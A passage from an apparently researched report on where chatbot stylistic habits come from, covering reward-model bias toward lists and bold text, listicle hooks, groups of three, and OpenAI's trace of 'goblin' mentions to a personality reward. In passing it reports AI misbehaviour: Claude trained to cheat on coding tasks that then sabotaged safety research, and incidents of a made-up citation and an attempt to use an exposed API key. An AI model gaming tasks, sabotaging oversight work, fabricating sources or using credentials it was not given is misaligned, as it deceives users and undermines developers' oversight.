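Comparing checkpoints can't settle the question, because each stage of training changes many things at once. Peng and colleagues propose an experiment that would change only one. Researchers would train a single SFT model on two versions of the preference data, one with the contrasts left in and one with them edited out of otherwise unchanged answers. They would keep the prompts, the mix of sources and the amount of training fixed. They would repeat the training on each version with several random seeds, since a single run could differ by chance.

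If the model trained on the unedited pairs used more contrasts than the other model, the preference for those sentences would be a cause of the habit. If contrasts increased equally in both models, the cause would have to be something else that the data or the method rewards, such as a generally emphatic tone. Researchers could also label the function of each contrast to see whether training adds needless ones in particular or makes the form more common everywhere. They could then vary how strongly the pairs favour contrasts to estimate how large a preference it takes to reach the rates of commercial models.

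Boggia tested ways to reduce the construction in Italian. A one-line instruction cut its frequency by between half and nearly three-quarters. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, removed it almost entirely when applied to an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. Adjusting the adapter's strength could bring the rate back to the human level. Example answers alone can therefore greatly change how often the construction appears, so a retraining experiment that varied only the preference data would leave them untested as a plausible source of the habit.

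## Lists, listicle hooks and groups of three

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, added a few examples that favoured lists to a reward model's training data and traced the effect through to the tuned chatbot. Nobody has yet run a similar experiment to see where a model's contrasts come from, by retraining it on two versions of the same preference data. There is much less evidence for two related devices, the listicle hook ("Here's why", "7 ways to") and the group of three, than for lists.

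Readers treat some of these devices as signs of AI writing. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, collected 11,882 tags that English Wikipedia editors had placed on pages they believed contained AI-generated text. The editors gave reasons for about half of the tags, including the "rule of three" and undue list styling.

### Lists before chatbots

Some of the oldest surviving texts are Mesopotamian clay tablets that list goods or words. By 1997 the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen was advising web writers to use bullet points and subheadings, because most visitors skimmed the page.

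A list suits a recipe or a set of options, but it can damage an argument, because bullet points tend to drop the words that connect one step to the next. Software can easily count list items by looking for lines that start with a hyphen or a number, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures bold text by counting double asterisks.

Whether an answer needed a list is a matter of judgment. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) gives "excessive use of bullet points" as an example of formulaic writing, and Wu and colleagues mention headings in a short exchange, but neither "excessive" nor "short" has a fixed threshold. Freeburg attributes unrequested headings to the same markdown habit as em dashes, though the research on preference data offers a more direct explanation.

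### What judges prefer

Zhang and colleagues first compared preferred and rejected answers in four preference datasets. Both people and GPT-4 tended to prefer answers with lists and bold text, and GPT-4's preference was usually stronger. But the preferred answers were also longer. In about 50,000 human judgments from the comparison site Arena, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected answers averaged 160. Longer answers have more room for lists, so these data can't show that the lists themselves caused the preference.

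To isolate the effect of formatting, the researchers removed the list formatting from answers, producing 200 pairs that were otherwise identical. They did the same for bold text. A judge with no preference about formatting should choose the formatted version about half the time. The table counts each tie as half a win.

| Judge | Chose the list | Chose the bold text |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 93.5% | 97% |
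| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 88.75% | 99.25% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 84% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 75.75% | 89.5% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 68.5% | 95.5% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 50.5% | 98% |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | 50% | 37.5% |

With 200 pairs, a judge with no preference could land about seven percentage points from 50% by chance, so five of the seven judges clearly favoured lists. Of the other two, ArmoRM scores several qualities of an answer separately, and Zephyr's developers trained it on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 graded helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following one at a time. Grading specific qualities may reduce the influence of appearance, although ArmoRM still chose the bold text almost every time.

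OffsetBias fine-tuned FsfairX on data meant to remove several biases, but formatting was not one of them. The fine-tuning raised the model's preference for lists from 68.5% to 84%.

Formatting can also outweigh content. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4 compared two answers to a question about the last word spoken at the end of the world. It preferred the second, which drew on religious, literary and philosophical sources. When the researchers added bold text and a list to the first answer, GPT-4 preferred the first.

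### How a few examples can teach a model to write lists

The next experiment tested how much biased data it takes to make a reward model prefer lists. Zhang and colleagues took UltraFeedback pairs, removed any that contained a list, and trained a reward model on the rest. They then trained others on the same data plus a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected one was the same answer without the list.

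| List-favouring pairs added | Chose the list |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% |

The smallest addition, at most about 100 pairs, produced most of the effect. The further changes from later additions are individually too small to distinguish from chance.

The result probably overstates how sensitive reward models are in practice. The researchers had deleted all the other lists, so every list in the training data was in a winning answer. An ordinary dataset also has lists in losing answers, which would offset the effect of those in winning answers, so a hundred extra pairs would probably change the reward model much less.

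Zhang and colleagues then used the reward models to tune Meta's Llama 3 8B chat model. The chat model wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and DPO trained the chat model on the best and worst. The chat model already wrote many lists, and tuning made them more frequent. Tuning with a reward model trained on added lists and bold text increased the use of both more than tuning with the unbiased reward model did.

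Lists also became more common with the reward model that had chosen them only 51% of the time. The paper concludes that deleting formatted examples isn't enough to prevent the bias. The increase could also have happened because the reward model favoured longer or more thorough answers, which tend to contain lists.

Online training increased formatting more than a single round of DPO did. In online training, the model keeps writing new answers as it changes, and the reward model scores them. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the model used about as much formatting as one trained with ordinary DPO on all 60,000, and later rounds increased it further. The researchers also reset the reference model after each round, which in theory has the same effect as a smaller drift penalty.

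These experiments used 8-billion-parameter models and a bias that the researchers inserted. They show that a preference for lists can pass from the data to the reward model and then to the chatbot. OpenAI has not released the data needed to determine how much of ChatGPT's formatting arose this way.

Developers can reduce the bias, but the simple method of deleting every pair with lists or bold text removed 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate. Training the reward model to score quality and formatting separately worked better. It cut the preference for lists from 92.5% to 54%, and accuracy on a standard test did not fall in any of its four categories.

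### People like lists too

A reward model's preference for lists is a distortion only if people don't share it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compares reward models' preferences with people's. The researchers took 100 one-sentence questions from Arena and had GPT-4o rewrite the answer to each, once as a list and once as prose. Since both versions were rewritten, a general preference for rewritten text couldn't favour either. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted.

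The models chose the list version 89.5% of the time. The reward models differed from the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, compared with more than half for jargon and vagueness. If both figures describe the same models, the human majority must have preferred the list in at least about three-quarters of the pairs. The questions may have favored lists, since one example, about the health benefits of regular exercise, is easy to answer with a list.

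The training data for these reward models showed a similar preference. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer contained a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. That is a much larger advantage than the 52.4% that Juzek and Ward measured for abstracts full of overused words. Under the Bradley–Terry model it corresponds to a reward bonus of

$$\ln\frac{0.655}{0.345} \approx 0.64$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, tuning to the optimum would multiply the odds of a list by $e^{6.4}$, or about 600. If 5% of answers contained a list before tuning, 97% would afterwards. The real effect should be smaller, because answers with lists may also be better in other ways and few developers train to the optimum. Still, the preference is strong enough that explaining lists, unlike explaining "delve", doesn't require an unusual group of raters.

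People generally like lists, but not in every answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models on pairs of answers from Arena in which the user preferred the shorter one, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much markdown. A reward model that has learned only that long, formatted answers usually win will get these pairs wrong. The set includes only pairs with this outcome, so it can't be used to estimate how often users prefer the shorter answer.

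### Listicle hooks

A listicle is an article in the form of a list, and a hook is an opening meant to keep people reading. "7 ways to save money" leads readers to expect a specific number of useful items. "Here's why" introduces an explanation but delays it, and "Here's the thing" only signals that something important is coming.

Authors and advertisers used such openings long before the web. Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People* (1936) has a part called "Six Ways to Make People Like You". A 1920s advertisement for a music course began "They Laughed When I Sat Down at the Piano", which leaves the reader wondering what happened next. Online publishers could later count the clicks on each headline and reuse the kinds that drew the most.

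Researchers call the missing information in such a headline a curiosity gap. *Te Ahorré Un Click* ("I Saved You a Click", 2025), a study of clickbait in Spanish news, cites George Loewenstein's review of the psychology of curiosity, a collection of clickbait from Twitter and research on effective newspaper headlines. Loewenstein argues that people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know.

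A search for "here's why" returns both hooks and plain explanations. "Here's why the build failed: the path is wrong" gives the explanation immediately, while "Your build failed, and here's why that matters more than you think" withholds it. For a useful count, someone would need to check whether each answer could have started with the information itself.

### How much of the web consists of listicles

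Wettig and colleagues measured the share of listicles in their corpus of 200 billion tokens and how two quality filters changed that share. Their category includes BuzzFeed-style articles, top-ten lists and pages such as "4 best places to visit in X". The FineWeb-Edu filter favours educational text, and the DCLM-fasttext filter favours text that resembles chatbot conversations.

| Format | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
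|---|---|---|---|
| Listicles | 3.1% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Spam and ads | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

Both filters removed most of the product pages but left the share of listicles almost unchanged. Boggia suggests that models learned emphatic phrasing from promotional copy, though he calls this "a plausible pressure rather than a measured one". Filtering a corpus this way would greatly reduce the influence of product pages and advertising, but not that of listicles.

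Listicles make up 3.1% of the corpus's text, but hooks are far rarer. If every listicle had 1,000 words and one hook in its title, listicles would contribute about three hooks per 100,000 words of the corpus. Personal blogs, which make up 22.9% of the corpus, may well contain more instances of "here's the thing" than listicles do, but the classification can't confirm this because it labels whole pages and doesn't count phrases. The shares are estimates, since a small model assigned the labels by imitating a larger one.

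### Requested and unrequested hooks

A hook that a model writes on request isn't evidence of a tic. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) describes steering a model towards more engaging versions of neutral headlines. A report that Harry Kane had broken a personal record became a question about what was behind his "remarkable milestone". Also steering the model away from clickbait could make the result more restrained. The model can therefore produce a curiosity gap, and the strength of that gap depends on the instructions.

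People often begin LinkedIn posts with a hook, so a model that does the same when asked for one may be following the genre. But if someone asks how a vaccine works and the answer begins "Here's the thing", the request does little to explain the hook. A fair test would give models both kinds of task and compare each response with what people write for the same purpose.

The available counts come close to such a test without quite providing it:

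- *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) searched 145,090 texts for word pairs that distinguish each of five models from the others. One of the most distinctive for Qwen3-32B was "here's twist", presumably from phrases like "here's the twist" with the small words removed. The comparison included no human text, so Qwen may use the phrase more than other models without using it more than people.
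- Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, gave 18 models 112 routine tasks, such as emails, essays, social posts and workplace messages. The typical model used engagement prompts, which invite readers to respond, no more often than people did in older collections of similar writing. But some of the tasks had told the models to leave such prompts out, which would lower their rate.

*SlopBench* also measures repeated openings without a list of suspicious phrases. Each model answers the same request up to ten times, and the software finds the most common first five words. If four of ten answers begin identically, the share is 0.4. Even ten different openings would give a share of 0.1, so the score subtracts that minimum and rescales the rest:

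$$\frac{0.4 - 0.1}{1 - 0.1} \approx 0.33$$

This would detect a favourite hook that nobody had thought to look for. It would also detect ordinary openings such as "Thank you for your email", and it counts "Thanks for sending this" and "Thank you for sending this" as different openings.

No study here shows that raters or reward models favour "Here's why". The nearest evidence concerns what Zhang and colleagues call affirmative openings, such as "Sure, here are five countries that start with the letter 'S'". GPT-4 Turbo preferred answers with these openings 88.75% of the time, and Skywork-Critic 85%. But four of the other five judges more often chose the version without one, and Zephyr chose the opening only 21% of the time. Judges evidently differ much more about openings than about bold text. An affirmative opening also shows that the model accepts the request, which a hook does not.

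The origin of unrequested hooks is therefore unknown. Models could have learned them from listicles and blogs, from example answers, or from judges who found them lively. The evidence also doesn't establish that models use hooks more often than people writing for the same purpose.

### Groups of three

In rhetoric, a group of three is called a tricolon. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) defines it as three parallel units in succession whose symmetry makes the statement feel complete, and gives the example "The hypothesis is parsimonious, falsifiable, and empirically grounded."

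Julius Caesar's "I came, I saw, I conquered" is the best-known ancient example of a group of three. Abraham Lincoln ended the Gettysburg Address with "government of the people, by the people, for the people". People sometimes shorten longer groups to three. In 1940 Winston Churchill offered "blood, toil, tears and sweat", which many remember as "blood, sweat and tears". Ancient orators sometimes used more than three. Boggia quotes Cicero's description of Catiline's flight from Rome, "Abiit, excessit, evasit, erupit", which uses four verbs for leaving.

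Bakhshi counted tricolons in 225 argumentative texts, 75 each by expert writers, non-expert writers and language models. The experts wrote for outlets such as *Aeon*, *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian*, and the non-experts for *Medium* and *Real Life*, all before ChatGPT was released. The models were GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they wrote essays on questions drawn from the experts' topics.

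| Average | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricolons per text | 3.73 | 4.87 | 7.13 |
| Sentences per text | 92.8 | 96.7 | 104.7 |
| Tricolons per 100 sentences | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| Rhetorical questions per text | 5.55 | 5.11 | 2.28 |

The paper emphasises that models used nearly twice as many tricolons as experts. The models' texts also had more sentences, and adjusting for the average sentence counts in the table reduces the ratio to about 1.7. Compared with the non-experts, the adjusted ratio is only about 1.35. Many chatbot users write more like the non-experts than like contributors to *The New Yorker*, so the smaller ratio may be closer to the difference they notice.

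Tricolon counts for individual model and expert essays overlap a great deal. If the counts were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen model essay would contain more tricolons than a randomly chosen expert essay about three times out of four.

The models asked fewer than half as many rhetorical questions as either human group, and they did not differ significantly in how often they announced a numbered set of points, as in "Three factors drive the result". They also spread their rhetorical devices more evenly through the text, averaging 0.753 on a scale where 1 means perfectly even, compared with 0.666 for experts. Bakhshi takes this as a sign of habit, because a writer with a reason to be emphatic would concentrate the emphasis where it helps the argument.

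The prompt may have contributed to these differences. The models had instructions to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty, which the human writers did not have. A language model also did the counting, and Bakhshi did not formally test its reliability against human annotators. If that model detected tricolons more readily in polished machine prose, the difference would look larger than it is.

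### Why a computer can't simply count triads

The simplest way to count triads is to search for a word, a comma, another word, an optional comma, "and", and a third word. Consider this invented passage:

> The committee met in March, June and October. Its members read, amended, approved and signed the plan. They called it bold, humane and wise. It was a plan for the young, for the old, for everyone.

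| Words in the passage | What they are | Does the pattern match? |
|---|---|---|
| March, June and October | A list of three facts | Yes |
| amended, approved and signed | The end of a list of four facts | Yes |
| bold, humane and wise | A rhetorical triad | Yes |
| for the young, for the old, for everyone | A rhetorical triad | No |

The pattern matches three groups, only one of which is a rhetorical triad. It misses the other triad, and would miss Caesar's and Lincoln's, because they have no "and". A pattern that allowed longer phrases and didn't require "and" would match these triads, but it would also match many more plain lists.

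An annotator would need to know what the members said at the meeting to judge even "bold, humane and wise". The sentence is an accurate report if they praised exactly those qualities, but if they said only that they liked the plan, the writer added the adjectives for effect.

Errors of this kind can hide a real difference. Suppose a search finds ten groups of three per 1,000 words in both human and model text, but 30% of the human ones are rhetorical, compared with 60% of the model ones. The search would show no difference, even though the model uses twice as many rhetorical groups of three. A search can just as easily show a difference that doesn't exist, and Boggia's search for contrasts was far less accurate on human text than on model text.

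*SlopBench* uses fixed patterns to detect the rule of three, and its results are mixed. A score of 0 means models use the patterns no more often than people do, and 100 means they use them at least three times as often. The rule of three scored 0 in two of the four kinds of writing and 100 in a third. In the fourth, neither people nor models used the patterns. The human texts are emails, blogs, tweets and chat messages on different subjects from the models' texts, so genre and topic could explain some of these results.

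*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that in academic writing, every model tested joined phrases with words like "and" (coordination) more often than people did. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey, cites an earlier study that also found more coordination in AI text. But coordination includes pairs such as "salt and pepper", so these results are only indirect evidence and don't show a preference for groups of three.

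Researchers could test for that preference by measuring what share of all series have exactly three items. Suppose a person writes ten series, of which four have two items, four have three and two have four. A model writes twenty, of which eight have two items, eight have three and four have four. The model has produced twice as many groups of three, but they make up 40% of the series in both texts, so it uses more series in general without favoring threes. Bakhshi's count of tricolons can't distinguish a tendency to write series from a tendency to write threes because it has no matching count of pairs and fours.

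None of these studies traces groups of three to a stage of training. Bakhshi compared people only with tuned models, so the excess could come from pretraining text, example answers or preference tuning. The method that Zhang and colleagues used for lists could test the role of preference tuning. Researchers would remove one adjective from sentences that have three, ask people which version they prefer, and score both versions with reward models. A preference for three over two might only be a preference for length, so they would also need versions with four.

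## Goblins in ChatGPT, a tic traced by its developer

Outside researchers had to guess at the cause of the tics described so far, because they couldn't inspect the rewards and training data of the models with the strongest habits. OpenAI could inspect both when its own models began to mention goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to make one optional personality more playful.

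The goblins appeared mostly in metaphors. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the Hacker News user pants2 quoted ChatGPT as writing "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast".

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI first measured how often ChatGPT used the words "goblin" and "gremlin". Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company was checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few uses of the two words asked to include them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which OpenAI did not find especially alarming at the time.

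It's hard to say whether it should have, because OpenAI gives no absolute rates, as Bogdanovici points out in *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*. A rise from 4 to 11 mentions per million answers would also be a 175% increase, and few users would notice it.

### One personality with most of the goblins

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, in early 2026, and OpenAI looked at which conversations contained the words. The words were especially common among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's preset personalities. Selecting it instructed the model to be an enthusiastic mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

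| Personality | Share of ChatGPT responses | Share of "goblin" mentions | Mentions per response, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 2.5% | 66.7% | 26.7 |
| All others | 97.5% | 33.3% | 0.34 |

Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other ChatGPT responses. OpenAI reasonably argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly, but the concentration doesn't show that training was responsible. An instruction to be playful might lead a model to mention goblins even if it had never been rewarded for doing so. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also talk about fantasy games more than other users.

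OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. If former Nerdy users then received answers like everyone else's, total mentions should have fallen by about two-thirds. The drop confirms that the personality mattered, but it is weak evidence about the role of rewards, since withdrawing an instruction doesn't require retraining. Retiring the personality also would not have removed the other third of the mentions, which came from users who had never selected Nerdy.

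### What the reward favoured

OpenAI suspected the training that teaches models to follow personality instructions, because mentions of goblins had become more common with successive releases. For each task in a reinforcement learning run, it used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the model's answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with those containing neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

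This is the most direct evidence in the investigation. It compares answers to the same task, so differences between tasks can't explain the result, and the scores come from the reward OpenAI actually used. Juzek and Ward had to recruit their own participants to test a similar idea about "delve".

The percentage doesn't measure the size of the preference, because a dataset counts as positive whether the creature answers scored far higher or only slightly higher. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that could produce 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive. If each dataset were equally likely to lean either way, 16 or more of 21 would be positive about 1% of the time.

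The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the word itself. An answer that calls a software bug a goblin is probably playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the answer again would separate the word's effect from that of the general playfulness, much as Peng and colleagues did with contrasts, but OpenAI reports no such test.

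Goblins could have spread even if the reward didn't specifically favor them. Oks (2026), in *Language models are weird for the same reason human cultures are weird*, points out that pretraining gives a model feedback on every token, while later training often gives one score to a whole answer. That score doesn't separate the features that earned it from incidental ones, so training reinforces both. Oks compares this to early Mesoamerican farmers, who soaked maize in an alkaline solution that prevented a deadly disease. Because they couldn't tell which of their practices worked, they also blew on the maize before cooking it, which had no effect.

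Oks also writes that human raters gave the high scores. OpenAI says only that "we" gave them, and a language model could have graded the answers against a description of the personality. The goblins may therefore reflect either the human raters' sense of humour or what a grading model had learned to associate with nerds. OpenAI doesn't explain why its reward favoured creatures over other kinds of playful language.

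### How the habit reached other answers

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was present. To find out whether the habit was spreading to answers without the instruction, OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, both with and without it. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from Nerdy training to ordinary answers.

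A model uses one set of weights for all prompts, so a change that makes goblins more likely under one instruction can make them more likely under others. The formula for optimal preference tuning doesn't predict this, because it treats each prompt separately and leaves the odds of goblins unchanged where they earn no extra reward.

Anthropic's *persona selection model* offers a broader explanation for such transfer. In this account, a language model learns human-like characters in pretraining, and later training refines a single assistant character drawn from them. For example, training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also taught it to sabotage safety research. By the same reasoning, rewarding mentions of goblins in one setting could lead the assistant to mention them in every setting, though Anthropic's account isn't about goblins and nobody has tested it on them.

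Both rates grew by the same factor, so the ratio between them didn't change. OpenAI doesn't mention it, but if the training samples resembled real conversations, this stage of training can't have created the 78-fold gap between Nerdy and the other personalities. Most of the gap must come from the instruction itself, differences between users, or earlier training. The gap led OpenAI to examine the right reward, but its size doesn't measure that reward's effect.

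Another reward that favoured goblins and applied in both conditions would also have produced equal growth. The comparison of rewards makes this less likely, since the Nerdy reward was the one that stood out. A stronger test would be to repeat the training from the same checkpoint without the Nerdy reward and see whether goblins still increased in ordinary answers. OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

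### Rewarded answers as training data

The habit could also pass from one model to the next. OpenAI describes a loop that begins when a reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins. The model then mentions goblins more often in the answers it generates during training. When developers reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the model trained on them learns the habit by imitation, without a reward for it.

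Such a loop can turn modest increases into a large one. If each generation of models multiplied the rate of goblins by 2.75, the increase OpenAI measured after GPT-5.1, the rate after three generations would be $2.75^3$ times the original, or about 21 times. In practice the growth should be slower, because reused answers make up only part of the examples.

OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. It doesn't say how many examples it found or how many of them were reused answers.

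GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. Reused answers can explain that increase without the Nerdy instruction, which GPT-5.5 didn't have. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may also have affected it directly. OpenAI doesn't separate the two effects.

### The remedies

Besides retiring the personality, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested the model in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction was never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

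An instruction can suppress a habit, but the habit remains in the model's weights. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the ban, for users who want it to mention the creatures. The other two measures should address the causes of the habit, but because OpenAI applied them together, a drop in creature mentions in later models would not show whether the reward or the reused examples had mattered more.

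### Earlier sightings

OpenAI concedes that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) uses the blogger's own chat history to date it more precisely. "Gremlin" first appears there on 23 November 2024, in a conversation with GPT-4o, and "goblin" on 27 March 2025. Both words became frequent that spring.

ChatGPT was already using the word "goblin" five months before Willison (2025) published *GPT-5 Thinking in ChatGPT (aka Research Goblin) is shockingly good at search* on 6 September 2025. The dates rule out his nickname for GPT-5 as the source of the word, a possibility some readers had raised.

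Human writing already had plenty of goblins and similar creatures. Ace Linguist points to Tumblr, where users have long called themselves gremlins and "art goblins", and notes that Tumblr's owner and Reddit both reportedly agreed in 2024 to supply OpenAI with training data. A reply to pants2 mentions that engineers blame "gremlins in the machine" for faults they can't explain. A comment on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes an early Unix manual for programmers, in which a gnome deep in the system gathers the characters they type.

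These sources explain how ChatGPT could have produced creature metaphors before any reward favoured them, but not why it used them as often as it did. One person's chats can show that GPT-4o used "gremlin", but nobody has compared how often it used the word with how often people do in equally casual chats. The word may have been ordinary slang in 2024 and become a tic only later, or an earlier reward may already have favoured it.

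### What outsiders could find out

Users had noticed the goblins before OpenAI explained them. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* reported that the ban on mentioning them became public because OpenAI had posted Codex's instructions on GitHub. Arena then confirmed the habit in its own traffic, where no instruction suppressed it.

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports roughly an hour of tests on five GPT models, run to look for the cause. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. In ten answers about fantasy and adventure, it never mentioned a goblin. The author took the results as evidence against human feedback as the cause, and leaned towards the explanation that coding sometimes brings out the habit.

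The tests were too small to rule out frequent goblin mentions, since zero in ten answers is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%. The questions were also unlikely to prompt metaphors, where users had been finding the goblins. The blogger Scott Alexander came closer to OpenAI's later account when he guessed that a couple of raters must have liked goblin imagery and that training had amplified that preference.

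Only OpenAI could check that guess, and it chose when to publish the answer. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* notes that the explanation followed public discussion of the ban. In its March release note, copied on devicebase, OpenAI said it was retiring Nerdy "to simplify options and improve response quality" and did not mention goblins. OpenAI's account is still valuable evidence, and unflattering enough to be credible, but outsiders can't rerun the analysis or see which other rewards OpenAI examined.

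No other laboratory appears to have published a comparable investigation of a stylistic tic. Hillebrandt reports in *WaClaude* that Anthropic told Claude in its system prompt to avoid words such as "genuinely" and "honestly", and that Claude kept using them. Such an instruction shows that a developer considers a habit a fault, but not where the habit came from.

OpenAI has since committed to reporting misbehaviour sooner, even when it hasn't found the cause, according to Pearl's *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (2026). The first six reports, in September 2026, covered incidents such as a made-up citation and an attempt to use an exposed API key, but none was about style.

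Swearing is a more recent habit, and no cause has been published. In the summer of 2026, users noticed that ChatGPT had started swearing in ordinary conversations. Hi-News.ru's *ChatGPT внезапно начал материться. Что с ним произошло?* (2026) notes that this coincided with free users being moved to GPT-5.6 Luna, but that OpenAI had not confirmed a connection.

For *Who Else Gives a F*ck?* (2026), Vals AI searched the reasoning that 102 models wrote during 200,353 test runs. Only 14 models used swear words, and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro used them most often, in 8.2% of its runs. The six models that used the strongest language were all released in mid-July 2026 or later. An outside count like this can show which models swear and when the change occurred, but explaining it would require the models' training records.

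### Repeating the investigation for the em dash

To trace the em dash in the same way, a researcher would need answers from successive checkpoints, the score each reward gave each answer, and the fine-tuning examples with a record of who or what wrote each one. OpenAI presumably has all of this for its own models but has released none of it.

The analysis would also be harder for em dashes. "Goblin" is rare enough that Codex could sort answers by whether they contained the word. Nearly every long answer from GPT-4.1 contains an em dash, so a researcher would have to compare the number of dashes per word in answers of similar length to the same prompt. The researcher would then replace the dashes with commas or full stops and score the answers again, to separate a preference for dashes from a preference for the kind of prose that contains them.

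OpenAI was also lucky that one personality accounted for most of the goblins. Nobody has reported a similar concentration for dashes. Sam Altman said OpenAI added dashes because users liked them, which suggests a broader preference that the model might have learned from several rewards and many example answers. If ten rewards each favoured dashes slightly, none would stand out in an audit.

The final step would be to retrain a model twice, once with rewards that ignore dashes and once with the dashes edited out of the example answers. Peng and colleagues propose a similar controlled retraining for contrasts. Researchers could already try this with Olmo 3's public training data, but they would not learn what happened in GPT-4.1.

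## Base and tuned models compared across many features

OpenAI traced the goblins with records that nobody else has. Outside researchers have used open models to study whether the style of chatbot prose as a whole comes from pretraining or from later tuning. Their findings seem to conflict. One team reports that most of a model's repeated sentence patterns come from its pretraining data. Others report that base models write much like people and that tuning changes this, while one researcher found no significant effect of tuning.

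### Sentence patterns from pretraining

*Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) calls a grammatical pattern a syntactic template if it recurs often enough. Two phrases can share a pattern without sharing their main words. In the paper's examples, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" both follow the sequence article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun.

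To find templates, they replaced every word in a collection of texts $T$ with its part of speech, which gave a sequence of tags $f(T)$. A template is any run of tags in $f(T)$ that occurs at least $\tau$ times. They looked for runs of four to eight tags and kept the 100 most frequent. They compared summaries by nine tuned models with human-written summaries. The table covers templates of six tags.

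| Summaries of | Human texts with a template | Model texts with a template | Templates per word, people | Templates per word, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 46% | 89% to 99.6% | 0.040 | 0.041 to 0.151 |
| News | 36% | 83% to 97% | 0.013 | 0.024 to 0.042 |
| Medical evidence | 83% | 67% to 99.7% | 0.049 | 0.011 to 0.052 |

The rates per word are the fairer comparison because they account for length. In news, all nine models used clearly more templates than people did. In film reviews, some models barely exceeded the human rate, and in medical summaries, a formulaic genre, seven of the nine fell below it.

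Shaib and colleagues then searched for the templates of one model, OLMo-7B, in its pretraining data. They tagged a sample of 10 billion tokens and listed the 50,000 most common runs of six tags. According to the abstract, 76% of templates in model text appear in the pretraining data, compared with 35% for human-authored text. The body of the paper gives 75% and 34%, but the second figure there is for randomly chosen non-template sequences, not human writing.

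That difference matters because templates are common by definition, and patterns common in one body of English tend to be common in another. A random sequence is usually rarer. Templates from the human summaries might have matched the pretraining data just as often, but the paper doesn't report a figure for them.

More direct evidence comes from Shaib and colleagues, who measured perplexity at successive checkpoints of pretraining. Perplexity is higher when a text is less predictable to the model. By the first checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens, text that matched a template had a perplexity of about 200, compared with 500 for other six-token sequences. The model had therefore learned these patterns long before any tuning.

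The templates came from the tuned version of OLMo, so patterns from pretraining evidently survive tuning, as Shaib and colleagues conclude. But they didn't count how often the base model used the same templates, so tuning could have doubled or halved their frequency without changing the result.

### Grammar compared with human continuations

Measuring a change in frequency requires base, tuned and human text of the same kind. For *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024; published in PNAS in February 2025), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues started with 12,000 English texts from six genres, including news, fiction, academic prose and podcast transcripts. They gave six models the first 500 or so words of each text and asked for 500 more in the same style. They could then compare each answer with the author's own next 500 words, which largely removes context shift. Discarding refusals and unusable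 answers left 8,290 texts.

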